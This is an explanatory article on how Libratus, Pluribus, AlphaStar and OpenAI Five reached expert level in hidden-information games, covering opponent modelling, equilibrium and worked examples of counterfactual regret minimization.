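# Poker, StarCraft and Dota 2 programs that beat experts without explicit models of their opponents' minds

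## The games, the four programs and three meanings of "modelling an opponent"

Between 2017 and 2019, four computer programs reached or passed the level of leading human players at games in which players cannot see everything their opponents have. Libratus and Pluribus, built by the computer scientists Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, play no-limit Texas hold'em poker. DeepMind's AlphaStar plays the war game StarCraft II, and OpenAI's OpenAI Five plays the team battle game Dota 2. Earlier programs had beaten champions at chess and Go, where both players see the whole board. In poker, opponents' cards are hidden, and in the two video games, much of the enemy's army is usually out of sight.

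People who play these games well put a lot of effort into working out what the other player holds, what she is planning and whether she bluffs too much. None of the four programs has a component for reasoning about a particular opponent in this way. To understand how they managed without one, a reader needs to know the rules of the games, a little game theory and what "modelling an opponent" means, because researchers use the phrase for at least three different things.

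### No-limit Texas hold'em

Each hand starts with two players paying forced bets, the small blind and the big blind. Every player receives two private cards, and a first round of betting follows. The dealer then turns three shared cards face up (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after each step. On their turn, players can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise the bet. If all but one fold, the last player takes the pot without showing any cards. Otherwise the remaining players reveal their cards, and the best five-card hand made from a player's two private cards and the five shared cards wins.

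The rule about showing nothing makes opponents harder to study. Darse Billings pointed out in *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker* (2006) that a successful bluff usually leaves no evidence, so even a long record of someone's play is missing the most informative parts. Billings had played poker professionally before he became lead architect of the University of Alberta's poker research group.

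In limit poker, the rules fix the size of each bet. In no-limit poker, a player may bet any amount up to everything they have on the table, which makes the game far larger. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) gives about 10¹³ decision points for the two-player limit game and 10¹⁶¹ for the two-player ("heads-up") no-limit game that Libratus played.

Luck dominates any single hand, so researchers average results over thousands of hands. They measure win rates in mbb/game, or thousandths of a big blind won per hand. A heads-up player who folded every hand would lose 750 mbb/game, because the players alternate between paying the big blind and the small blind, which is half as large.

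### StarCraft II and Dota 2

A competitive game of StarCraft II normally has two players. Each picks one of three races, which have different units and buildings, and starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, soldiers, buildings or research. Spending on the economy brings in more resources later but leaves the base weaker now, and much of the strategy lies in balancing the two. A player loses when all their buildings are destroyed.

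In StarCraft, both players act at once, and each sees enemy units only where their own units can see them. Players call the unseen part of the map the fog of war, and they scout it by sending a unit to find out what the opponent is building. A player who doesn't scout may face a fleet of aircraft with an army that can only shoot at the ground. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes games of about ten minutes and thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. It also stresses that StarCraft strategies form cycles, in which one plan beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

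In Dota 2, two teams of five play against each other on a square map, with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Streams of small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base, and heroes collect gold from them to buy items that make the hero stronger. Towers defend the routes to each base by firing at enemies who come close. Each base contains a building called the ancient, and a team wins by destroying the other side's ancient. Teammates share what they see, but they can't see areas of the map away from their own units and buildings.

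A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that its program made about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with around 80 moves in a typical game of chess.

### Strategies, equilibrium and exploitability

All three are imperfect-information games, meaning that some of the state, such as cards or units, is hidden from a player. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation the player can distinguish. When a neural network supplies the rule, researchers usually call it a policy. A heads-up poker player who has just looked at her two cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands, and she must use the same action probabilities against all of them because she cannot tell which one her opponent holds.

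Rock-Paper-Scissors is the smallest useful example. It has hidden information too, if one imagines the first player writing down a choice and the second choosing without seeing it. Say the winner gains one point and the loser loses one. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the average gain per round is

- s − p for playing rock,
- r − s for playing paper,
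- p − r for playing scissors.

If an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, rock gains 0 on average, paper gains 1/4 and scissors loses 1/4. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that gains the most against this fixed strategy. If the opponent instead plays each option a third of the time, every reply gains 0 on average. Two players who both do this are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

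Brown and Sandholm define the exploitability of a strategy as how much more it loses to a worst-case opponent than an exact equilibrium strategy would. The rock-heavy player above has an exploitability of 1/4 point per round, and the even mixture's is zero.

Rock-Paper-Scissors is also a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. John von Neumann proved in the 1920s that such games always have an equilibrium strategy, and a player who uses it will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided the rules favour neither seat or the players take turns in each. Heads-up poker (ignoring the casino's fee) and two-player StarCraft II both belong to this class. Dota 2 has ten players, but Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), count it as a two-player game because teammates share one goal and can communicate without limits.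 Six-player poker is outside the class, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

The guarantee of not losing on average is modest, since in Rock-Paper-Scissors the even mixture doesn't win on average either, even against someone who always plays rock. In most games, though, an equilibrium player gains more from an opponent's mistakes. Suppose the rules allowed a fourth gesture that lost to the other three. The equilibrium player would still mix rock, paper and scissors evenly, and would win every round in which the opponent tried the new gesture, without having studied the opponent. Poker has many actions like the fourth gesture, but they are much harder to recognise.

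A player can try to win more by exploiting an opponent's weaknesses. Against someone who always plays rock, always playing paper wins every round until the opponent notices and switches to scissors. Brown and Sandholm note that, except with certain restricted methods, a player who leaves the equilibrium to exploit an opponent can be exploited in return. They add that, outside small games, the techniques available in 2019 needed far more hands than a human expert does to find an opponent's weaknesses.

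### Three things called modelling an opponent

The widest definition comes from Albrecht and Stone's 2017 survey, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*. It defines a model as any function that takes part of the history of an interaction as input and returns a prediction about another agent, such as its next action, general style or goals. That covers both a table of betting frequencies and a theory of someone's intentions. These differ enough that a claim such as "Pluribus does not model its opponents" can be true or false depending on which kind of model is meant.

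In the narrowest sense, an opponent model is an estimate of how one particular opponent plays, based on that opponent's behaviour. Billings gives the example of a player who has bet 40% of the time immediately after the flop. A program can infer that he normally bets there with roughly the best 40% of his hands, including some weak ones with a good chance of improving. Other players bet at different rates, and the right reply changes accordingly. One should call more often against a habitual bluffer and fold more often against someone who rarely bluffs.

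Poker programs also compute a range, which looks similar but requires no knowledge of the individual opponent. A range is the probability distribution over the hidden hands a player could hold, given the play so far. The program computes it the same way for any opponent, by assuming a strategy and applying Bayes' rule. The probability of a hand after a bet is proportional to its probability before the bet, times the probability that the assumed strategy makes that bet with that hand. Suppose 20% of hands are strong, and the assumed strategy always raises with strong hands and raises 25% of the time with the rest. After a raise, the probability of a strong hand increases from 20% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50%.

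Libratus and Pluribus both work with ranges of this sort. Pluribus also considers the range of hands it could itself be holding because, as Brown and Sandholm observe, if a player bets only with the best possible hand, everyone else will know to fold. Before acting, it works out what it would do with every hand it could have, so that its bets give away as little as possible, and then takes the action for its actual hand. Billings's group distinguished "generic" opponent modelling, which assumes one strategy for every player, from "specific" opponent modelling, which relies on a player's own record, and the shared label has since caused some confusion.

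Theory of mind goes further than either, attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to another agent and predicting its actions from them. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021) describes two programs built around this idea. ToMnet is an attempt to give artificial agents a humanlike theory of mind. SOM uses its own policy to infer an opponent's goal from what the opponent saw and did. The reasoning can also become recursive, as when one player considers what a second believes about the first. Nobody built anything of this kind into the four programs.

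AlphaStar and OpenAI Five choose actions with large neural networks that carry a memory of the game so far, and in training these networks could in principle learn to store expectations about the enemy in that memory. There is some evidence that this happened in OpenAI Five. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) trained small decoders to read the network's internal state and predict which objectives each team would take later in the game. Across 1,000 games the program played against itself, the decoders did better on states from later in training and could make correct predictions further ahead.

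This is suggestive, with two reservations. The "enemy" in those games was a copy of the same program, so the result does not show that the network could read a human team. A decoder can also succeed because the answer is easy to guess from the visible position, whether or not the network has worked it out. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows why a decoder should be compared with a baseline that uses only the visible position. It studied a different game-playing agent, which had learned to plan without being given a planner. Predicting that agent's next ten actions from its internal state beat the baseline, but not by a large margin. The internal plan took another form, and the researchers found it only by looking for more specific concepts.

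So none of the four programs has a component designed to infer what a given opponent believes, wants or tends to do. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five may still have learned to make such inferences during training.

General cognition is a separate, broader idea. It means reasoning ability that carries over to tasks outside the one a system was built or trained for. Albrecht and Stone think it evident that a general AI working across many domains alongside people and other agents would have to reason about their goals and beliefs. It does not follow that a program needs general cognition, or a theory of mind, to win at one game with hidden information.

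### What researchers expected

Billings, Papp and colleagues (1998), who built the poker program Loki, wrote in *Opponent Modeling in Poker* that for a world-class program "strong opponent modeling is essential". They had learned this partly from Loki, which did well in Internet games at first but then did worse as some opponents spotted patterns in its play and adjusted. Billings, Davidson and colleagues (2002) repeated the claim in *The challenge of poker*, where they presented Loki's successor, Poki, which kept statistics on each opponent.

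They had good arguments. A chess player can punish weak moves with strong ones without asking why the opponent is weak, whereas two bad poker players can make opposite mistakes that call for opposite replies. They also pointed to an international Rock-Paper-Scissors competition in which more than 50 programs played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. The equilibrium strategy drew its matches and finished in the middle of the table every time. The top places went to programs that searched for patterns in their opponents' choices.

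Besides, the alternative, computing an equilibrium strategy, looked out of reach. The 1998 paper quoted Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer, who doubted that anyone would ever solve a game as large as full-scale poker. They had written the first practical algorithm for finding equilibrium strategies in two-player games of this kind.

The Alberta researchers scored a player by total profit, including profit from weak opponents, and on that measure a strategy that ignores the opponent wins less than it could. Beating a few excellent professionals is a different test, since they make fewer gross errors to exploit. Still, the evidence of the time did not obviously favour equilibrium play, even between strong programs. By 2006 Billings could report that his group's game-theoretic program had become competitive with a world-class player, but also that VexBot, which modelled its opponents, eventually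 learned to beat every known program by a large margin. He wrote that equilibrium strategies were static and generally gave the opponent far too much credit.

In the OpenAI Five paper's list of what makes Dota 2 hard, Berner and colleagues similarly wrote that strong play under partial vision requires inference from incomplete data and "modeling the opponent's behavior". Yet their program has no separate opponent model. It chooses its moves with a single policy, which turns the history of observations into probabilities over actions. If strong play does require modelling the opponent, the network must have learned to do so during training.

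The table compares the four programs. The figures for Libratus come from Brown and Sandholm, those for Pluribus from their 2019 paper, those for AlphaStar from Vinyals and colleagues, and those for OpenAI Five from Berner and colleagues. AlphaStar's result is a rating from games on the public server, where it placed above 99.8% of ranked players. This put it in Grandmaster, the top league, but does not show that it could beat the best players in the world.

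| Program | Game | Year | Players | Method | Human game data | Strongest test against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | No-limit Texas hold'em | 2017 | 2 | Strategy computed in advance by self-play, refined during each hand | None for the strategy itself; opponents' bet sizes showed where to add detail overnight | Won by 147 mbb/game over 120,000 hands against four heads-up specialists |
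| Pluribus | No-limit Texas hold'em | 2019 | 6 | Strategy computed in advance by self-play, with limited search during each hand | None | Won 48 mbb/game (standard error 25) over 10,000 hands, each with five professionals at the table |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | 2019 | 2 | Imitation of human games, then reinforcement learning in a league of agents | 971,000 replays | Grandmaster with all three races, above 99.8% of ranked players |
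| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 (17 of 117 heroes) | 2019 | 10, in two teams | Reinforcement learning by self-play on a very large scale | None; people designed the reward and scripted some choices, such as item purchases | Beat the world champions, OG, 2–0; won 99.4% of 7,257 public games |

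## How counterfactual regret minimization learns to bluff without studying the opponent

Libratus and Pluribus work out most of their poker strategy before they meet any opponent, using a method called counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). Each program repeatedly plays hands against itself and shifts probability towards the actions that would have earned more. It learns to bluff without being programmed to, because a strategy without bluffs earns less. A game small enough to solve on paper shows why. The reason to aim for such a strategy is a guarantee that von Neumann proved.

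### The minimax guarantee

Imagine that player 1 has to announce her strategy, probabilities included, and player 2 then picks the reply that hurts her most. Her best announcement is the one with the highest worst-case average payoff. Now let player 2 announce first and player 1 reply. One would expect player 1 to do better the second time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that in a finite two-player zero-sum game she does exactly as well:

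max over σ₁ of (min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂)) = min over σ₂ of (max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂)) = v

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two players' strategies, u₁ is player 1's average payoff, and v is the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy guarantees player 1 an average payoff of at least v against every σ₂. This holds whether the opponent is a beginner, a champion or someone who has read the program's code, as long as the cards and the random draws stay secret, so player 1 doesn't need to know which of them she is facing.

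### A bet the size of the pot

Two players, a bettor and a caller, have reached the last round of betting with a pot of 1. The bettor holds either a certain winner or a worthless hand, with equal chance, and knows which. The caller holds a hand that beats only the worthless one. The bettor may bet 1 or check (decline to bet). If the bettor checks, both players show their cards. If the bettor bets, the caller may call or fold. The table gives the bettor's gain, treating the money already in the pot as belonging to neither player.

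| Bettor's hand | Checks | Bets, caller folds | Bets, caller calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Worthless | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The two players' gains always add up to 1, so one player can gain more only if the other gains less. Subtracting half the pot from each player's gain would make the game zero-sum without changing either player's best play.

Betting a winner never earns less than checking it, so the bettor always bets winners. The two remaining unknowns are the fraction b of worthless hands that he bets as a bluff and the probability c that she calls.

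A bluff earns him 1 when she folds and loses him 1 when she calls, so if she calls with probability c, it earns (1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c on average. If c is below 1/2, he should bluff with every worthless hand, but then she should always call. If c is above 1/2, he should never bluff, but then she should always fold. The strategies can be stable only at c = 1/2, where a bluff breaks even and he has no reason to change how often he bluffs.

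Her side of the problem turns on what a bet tells her. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he holds a winner after betting is

P(winner | bet) = (1/2) / (1/2 + b/2) = 1 / (1 + b).

If she calls, she loses 1 against a winning hand and gains 2 (the pot plus his bet) against a bluff. Calling breaks even when a winning hand is twice as likely as a bluff. The probability of a winning hand is then 2/3, which requires b = 1/2. In equilibrium, he bluffs with half of his worthless hands and she calls half of the time.

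His average earnings for any b and c are ½(1 + c) + ½b(1 − 2c). At b = 1/2 the terms in c cancel, so he earns 0.75 on average whatever she does.

| Bettor's strategy | Caller always calls | Caller always folds |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Bluffs half the worthless hands | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always bluffs | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The top and bottom rows show what an exploiter can gain. If he knows that she always folds, he can bluff every time and earn 1.0, but the same strategy earns 0.5 if she switches to calling. Against opponents this extreme, a right guess earns 0.25 more than equilibrium play, which requires no guess, and a wrong one earns 0.25 less. Guessing is therefore worthwhile only if he is right more than half the time.

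The bluffs in the middle row earn nothing by themselves against a caller who calls half the time, but they make the winning hands more profitable. If the bettor never bluffed, a sensible caller would always fold, and the bettor would earn 0.5 instead of 0.75. The proportions depend on the size of the bet, not on nerve or reading faces. For a bet of size s into the same pot, the bettor bluffs with a fraction s/(1 + s) of his worthless hands and the caller calls with probability 1/(1 + s), so a smaller bet, such as half the pot, means fewer bluffs and more calls.

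If the bettor checks his winning hands, his earnings against an equilibrium caller fall from 0.75 to 0.5. If he bluffs too often, they stay at 0.75, because she calls at exactly the rate that makes bluffs break even. A caller who had noticed the overbluffing would call every time and hold him to as little as 0.5. The Alberta group complained that equilibrium play fails to exploit mistakes like overbluffing, and in this small game the complaint is correct.

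### Regret matching

A poker strategy has an enormous number of unknowns that all depend on one another. Poker programs therefore approach the equilibrium by repeated small corrections instead of solving for it directly, as one can with two equations in two unknowns. The rule for these corrections comes from Hart and Mas-Colell's 2000 paper, *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*.

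The regret for an action is what it would have earned minus what the chosen action earned, with the opponent's action held fixed. A player using regret matching adds up the regrets for each action over all past rounds. In the next round, she picks each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, she picks at random.

The first two rounds below are a worked example from *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013), and the other two continue it. Each triple lists rock, paper and scissors in that order.

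| Round | Own choice | Opponent's choice | Regrets added | Running totals | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 4 | Rock | Scissors | 0, −2, −1 | 3, 1, 2 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 |

In round 1, the player lost with rock. Paper would have drawn, a regret of 1, and scissors would have won, a regret of 2. After round 3, her strategy happens to match the equilibrium mixture, but one round later it has moved away again. The current strategy typically keeps changing like this, and it may be poor in any given round.

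Regret matching is also predictable. As Neller and Lanctot point out, an opponent who understood the rule could do the same calculations, see which actions the player favored and exploit them before her regrets adjusted. This makes it risky against a live opponent. Poker programs instead run it in private, for both sides at once, and then keep the average of all the strategies each side used.

### Why the average approaches an equilibrium

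Player i's average regret after T rounds compares what she earned with what the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned against the same sequence of opposing strategies:

Rᵢ = max over σ′ᵢ of (1/T) Σₜ [uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(σᵗ)]

The superscript t marks the strategies in round t, and the subscript −i stands for everyone except player i. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, the 2007 paper by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues that introduced CFR, builds on a known theorem. If both players' average regrets in a zero-sum game are below ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching to another strategy.

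To prove this, let A be player 1's average payoff over the whole run, so that player 2's is −A. Because player 1's regret is below ε, no fixed strategy would have earned her more than A + ε on average against player 2's sequence of strategies. A fixed strategy earns the same average payoff against that sequence as against player 2's average strategy, so A + ε is also the most any strategy can earn against that average strategy. By the same reasoning, player 2 can earn at most −A + ε against player 1's average strategy, which therefore always earns at least A − ε, a lower limit 2ε below the upper one.

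The argument uses the fact that player 2's payoff is exactly −A. That step fails with three or more players, so the guarantee does not cover the multiplayer games Pluribus plays. For general games, Hart and Mas-Colell proved that regret matching leads to a broader set of outcomes called correlated equilibria, in which players may coordinate on a shared signal.

### From one choice to a whole game

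Poker has too many complete strategies for regret matching to treat each one as a single action. Zinkevich and colleagues found a way to keep separate regrets for each decision. They defined each decision by its information set, the group of positions that a player cannot tell apart. In the betting game, the caller has one information set, "facing a bet", which contains two positions, one where the bettor has a winner and one where he is bluffing.

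CFR computes the counterfactual value of each action a at each information set I of player i:

v(I, a) = Σₕ π₋ᵢ(h) · u(h, a)

The sum runs over the positions h in I. The term u(h, a) is player i's average payoff if she takes action a at h and everyone follows their current strategies afterward. The weight π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that the deal and the other players' actions lead to h. It leaves out player i's own action probabilities, as if she had been trying to reach h, hence the name "counterfactual". As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, this weighting keeps correcting the strategy at rarely visited information sets. Otherwise, a player who had stopped entering a line of play could never learn that it had become profitable.

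These weights already contain the opponent's range. Dividing each weight by their total gives the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to each hand he could hold, assuming he uses his current strategy.

The rest is regret matching at every information set, where σ(I, a) is the current probability of action a:

- v(I) = Σₐ σ(I, a) · v(I, a), the value of the current mixture;
- r(I, a) = v(I, a) − v(I), the regret for action a in this iteration;
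- R(I, a) = the sum of r(I, a) over all iterations so far;
- next σ(I, a) = max(R(I, a), 0) / Σ_b max(R(I, b), 0), or equal probabilities if no total is positive.

In the betting game, both players start by choosing at random. The bettor bets half the time with either hand, and the caller calls half the time. Facing a bet, the caller gives a weight of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to a winner and the same to a bluff. Calling is worth 1/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × 2 = 1/4, and folding is worth 0. Her current mixture is worth 1/8, so calling has a regret of +1/8 and folding −1/8. She therefore always calls in the second iteration. The bettor's regrets lead him to bet every winner from then on, but he still bluffs with half of his losing hands in the second iteration because bluffing broke even in the first.

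| Iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless hands bet | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bets called | 50% | 100% | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45% |

Bluffs lose money against a caller who always calls, so the bettor has stopped bluffing by iteration 3. He now bets only with a winning hand, so calling loses money, and by iteration 5 the caller always folds. A bluff then wins the whole pot. The bettor's total regret for not bluffing climbs from −0.75 to +0.5 in three iterations, and he starts to bluff again in iteration 7. The program has learned to bluff by comparing sums, without using any concept of deception.

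The players' strategies then keep cycling as each responds to the other, which is why the averages matter. Over these eleven iterations, the bettor has bluffed with an average of 52% of his worthless hands, close to the correct 50%. The caller has called only 29% of the time, and a bettor who knew this could win about 0.85 against her average strategy, compared with the game's value of 0.75. As the iterations continue, both averages approach 50%.

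The average needs one refinement. CFR weights each iteration's strategy at an information set by the probability that the player's own actions would have led there:

σ̄(I, a) = Σₜ πᵢᵗ(I) σᵗ(I, a) / Σₜ πᵢᵗ(I)

Without the weights, an iteration in which the player almost never reached a situation would count as much toward her average strategy there as one in which she reached it all the time. Neller and Lanctot call the averaging the most often misunderstood point about CFR. The average strategy converges to equilibrium, but the final strategy need not.

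The caller in the example was also slow to react. The bettor had been bluffing heavily since iteration 7, but she kept folding until iteration 10 because calling had accumulated a total regret of −1.25, which had to climb back to zero first. A later variant, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero after every update, so the program can return to an action as soon as it would do better than the current strategy. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, credit CFR+ with enabling a program called Cepheus to solve two-player limit hold'em, a full-scale poker game of the kind Koller and Pfeffer had doubted anyone would solve.

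### What the theory promised and what the first poker runs delivered

Correcting each decision separately might seem a doubtful way to improve a whole strategy. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that it works: a player's overall regret is never more than the sum of the positive counterfactual regrets at her information sets. They also bounded how fast it falls. After T iterations, average regret is at most

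Δ · |I| · √|A| / √T,

where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs, |I| is the number of information sets and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them. To halve the bound takes four times as many iterations.

This general bound is too loose to be useful for poker. The team's largest run covered a simplified version of two-player limit hold'em (an abstraction) with 57 million information sets, and lasted 2 billion iterations. At that size, the bound on average regret is more than a thousand times the largest possible swing in payoffs. The team also proved a tighter bound for poker, but their measurements are more convincing. They computed that a perfect opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the strategy within the simplified game, compared with 750 thousandths from a player who always folds. The run took less than 14 days on four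 processors, and the figure was below 13 thousandths after a tenth of the iterations.

That simplified game had about 1.6 × 10¹² positions, a hundred times more than anyone had solved before, but the full limit game has about 9 × 10¹⁷. The paper states explicitly that a strategy that is nearly unbeatable in the small version can still lose to an opponent who makes distinctions the small version leaves out. Libratus and Pluribus faced the same problem in a much larger game.

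### Exploring one player's actions and sampling the rest

The basic form of CFR goes through the entire game in every iteration, and no-limit poker is too large for even one complete pass. The 2007 runs had already avoided full passes by drawing the cards at random. In 2009, *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*, by Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, extended this idea to a family of methods called Monte Carlo CFR. Pluribus used the version called external sampling.

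In each iteration, the algorithm picks one player to update, whom Brown and Sandholm call the traverser, and deals a random hand. It draws one action from the current strategy of any other player who has to act, but when the traverser has to act, it tries every action and plays each one out to the end of the hand, branching again at each of her later decisions. It then compares the results, adds the differences to her regrets and moves on to the next player. For example, if the traverser faces a bet on the river, the algorithm works out what she would get for folding, for calling and for each raise against the single hand that the opponent holds in this deal.

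One such comparison is very noisy, since the opponent may happen to be bluffing. Over many iterations, though, hands and actions appear at the frequencies set by the deal and the opponent's strategy. These frequencies already supply the weights π₋ᵢ(h), so the sampled regrets equal the true ones on average.

Lanctot and colleagues proved that external sampling needs only a constant factor more iterations than full CFR for any chosen level of confidence. If the players make about the same number of decisions, each iteration takes roughly the square root of the work of a full one. In a test on a simple poker game with a 500-card deck and 22 million positions, a full iteration took 28 seconds and a sampled one about 100 microseconds. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, the champion poker programs computed their strategies in advance using Monte Carlo CFR, with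 some techniques for skipping unpromising branches.

### What self-play does assume about other players

CFR can work out what would have happened after a different action only because it has every player's strategy, which, as Brown and Sandholm note, lets it simulate the alternatives. During training, then, the program plays every seat and so has a perfect model of its opponents, in the widest sense of "model". Lanctot and colleagues list as a drawback that basic CFR cannot learn during play against an outsider whose strategy it doesn't have. Their paper also includes outcome sampling, a method that needs only a record of actions and could in principle learn against such an opponent. CFR also needs the exact rules, including the odds of every deal and the payoff of every ending, which are known in poker but not in many other situations.

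During play, Pluribus still uses its own strategy as its model of the opponents. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes how the program tracks each player's range, the probabilities of the hands that player might hold. There are 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, and to an observer who sees none of them, each pair starts with a probability of 1/1,326 for each player. When a betting round ends, Pluribus updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, assuming that every player follows Pluribus's strategy. It therefore assigns the same range to a reckless player and a timid one who make the same bets in the same situation.

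That range must be wrong for at least one of them. Suppose the caller in the betting game faces an opponent who never bluffs. When he bets, she still puts the chance that he has a winning hand at 2/3, though it is really 1. If she keeps calling half the time, she still holds him to 0.75, the value of the game. Calling at that rate protects her whether or not her belief is true.

The belief alone would not protect her, because calling and folding earn the same at 2/3. A caller who looked only at her own expected payoff might fold every time, and a bettor who noticed could bluff with everything and earn 1.0. This matters in practice when a program computes a new strategy in the middle of a hand, starting from ranges. Brown and Sandholm write that doing this while assuming that opponents have followed the program's own strategy, as Pluribus does, has no theoretical guarantee even with two players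 and can in some cases lead to highly exploitable play. An equilibrium strategy computed for the whole game doesn't have this weakness.

### CFR and policy gradients

OpenAI Five learned by policy gradient, a different form of self-play from counterfactual regret minimization, and since 2025 several groups have compared the two directly. A policy-gradient program plays against itself and, after each batch of games, adjusts its neural network to make actions that did better than expected more likely. It doesn't need to go back and try the alternatives.

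CFR and policy-gradient methods both compare an action's result with the current strategy's average. Policy-gradient researchers call the difference the action's advantage. Counterfactual regret is this advantage multiplied by the probability that the deal and the other players lead to the situation, as *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) explains. CFR adds up the regrets in a table, while a policy-gradient method uses the advantage to adjust a network.

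For years, researchers working on games with hidden information considered plain policy gradients unsound. In Rock-Paper-Scissors these methods go round in circles, as the bettor and the caller did, and they keep no average to cancel out the circling. So researchers built neural-network versions of CFR and of other methods backed by proofs. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that the plain methods had done poorly in earlier tests mostly because of bad settings, particularly too small a bonus for keeping the policy random. This bonus damps the circling.

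"Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games" presents software that computes exact exploitability in five games: a version of Liar's Dice, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and a small board game called Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The paper compares seven algorithms, trying 50 settings of each in every game and rerunning the best five from scratch. Over 7,000 training runs, three generic policy-gradient methods matched or beat the other four algorithms. ESCHER, the only algorithm based on counterfactual regret minimization, was not competitive in any of the five games.

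This counts against one way of combining CFR with neural networks, but much less against the version the poker programs used, which stores regrets in a table. Rudolph and colleagues describe table-based CFR as widely regarded as the gold standard, and they used a form of it to compute their near-equilibrium reference strategies. They also caution that four of their games resemble one another, that they tried only one CFR-based network method, and that preliminary tests suggested all the algorithms would keep improving after the 10 million steps they allowed.

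Later work has mostly refined the randomness bonus. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, observe that the bonus pulls the policy towards all actions equally, including hopeless ones. Their method pulls the policy towards a running average of the network's past parameters, which lowered exploitability in most of their small test games. The averaged network was often harder to exploit than the latest one, and CFR similarly relies on averages. *GARIP* (2026), which also uses a running average, reports an exploitability of 0.074 in the miniature poker game Leduc hold'em, against 0.116 for CFR after the same 3,000 iterations. CFR had not finished converging, so the paper calls the CFR figure a reference point. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports making CFR 80 times faster by compiling the game to run on graphics processors.

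Fan and Farina made the comparison closest to Libratus's game. They noticed that a standard way of estimating advantages has noise that grows in games like poker. In most single-player tasks, a trained program's actions become nearly certain, but a good poker strategy keeps mixing bets, calls and folds. The estimated value of an early action therefore depends on which later actions happened to be sampled. Their method, VRPO, averages over the possible later actions, much as full CFR does. It cut exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned competing methods in three mid-sized games.

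VRPO learned two-player no-limit hold'em by playing only against itself, for about 63 hours on four graphics cards. It then beat Slumbot, a strong program built with CFR that it had never studied, by 33 ± 19 mbb/game over a million hands. During play it did no calculation beyond running its network. The VRPO paper describes the win as not decisive and gives no general proof that VRPO converges. According to the paper, such methods have a clearer advantage in games like Stratego and the Chinese card game Dou Dizhu, where players hide so much and games last so long that CFR struggles to work through the possibilities. The match did not test whether a person could find weaknesses to exploit in VRPO over a million hands.

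## Libratus: two-player no-limit poker

Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many for counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) to solve the game directly, so Libratus solved much smaller problems. Before its match against professionals in January 2017, it computed a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game. During each hand it computed a more detailed strategy for the current situation, and overnight it computed replies to bet sizes that the simplified version had left out.

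### The blueprint

Much of the game's size comes from the freedom to bet any amount. In the version that researchers use, both players start every hand with $20,000, the blinds are $50 and $100, and bets are in whole dollars, so a player can have nearly 20,000 amounts to choose from. But a bet of $101 calls for almost the same reply as a bet of $100, so Brown and Sandholm kept only a few sizes at each point, mostly simple fractions and multiples of the pot that earlier programs had often used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. According to *Libratus*, a short description of the system, the simplified game gave the opponent more bet sizes than it gave the program. A real opponent's bet would then usually be close to one the program had studied.

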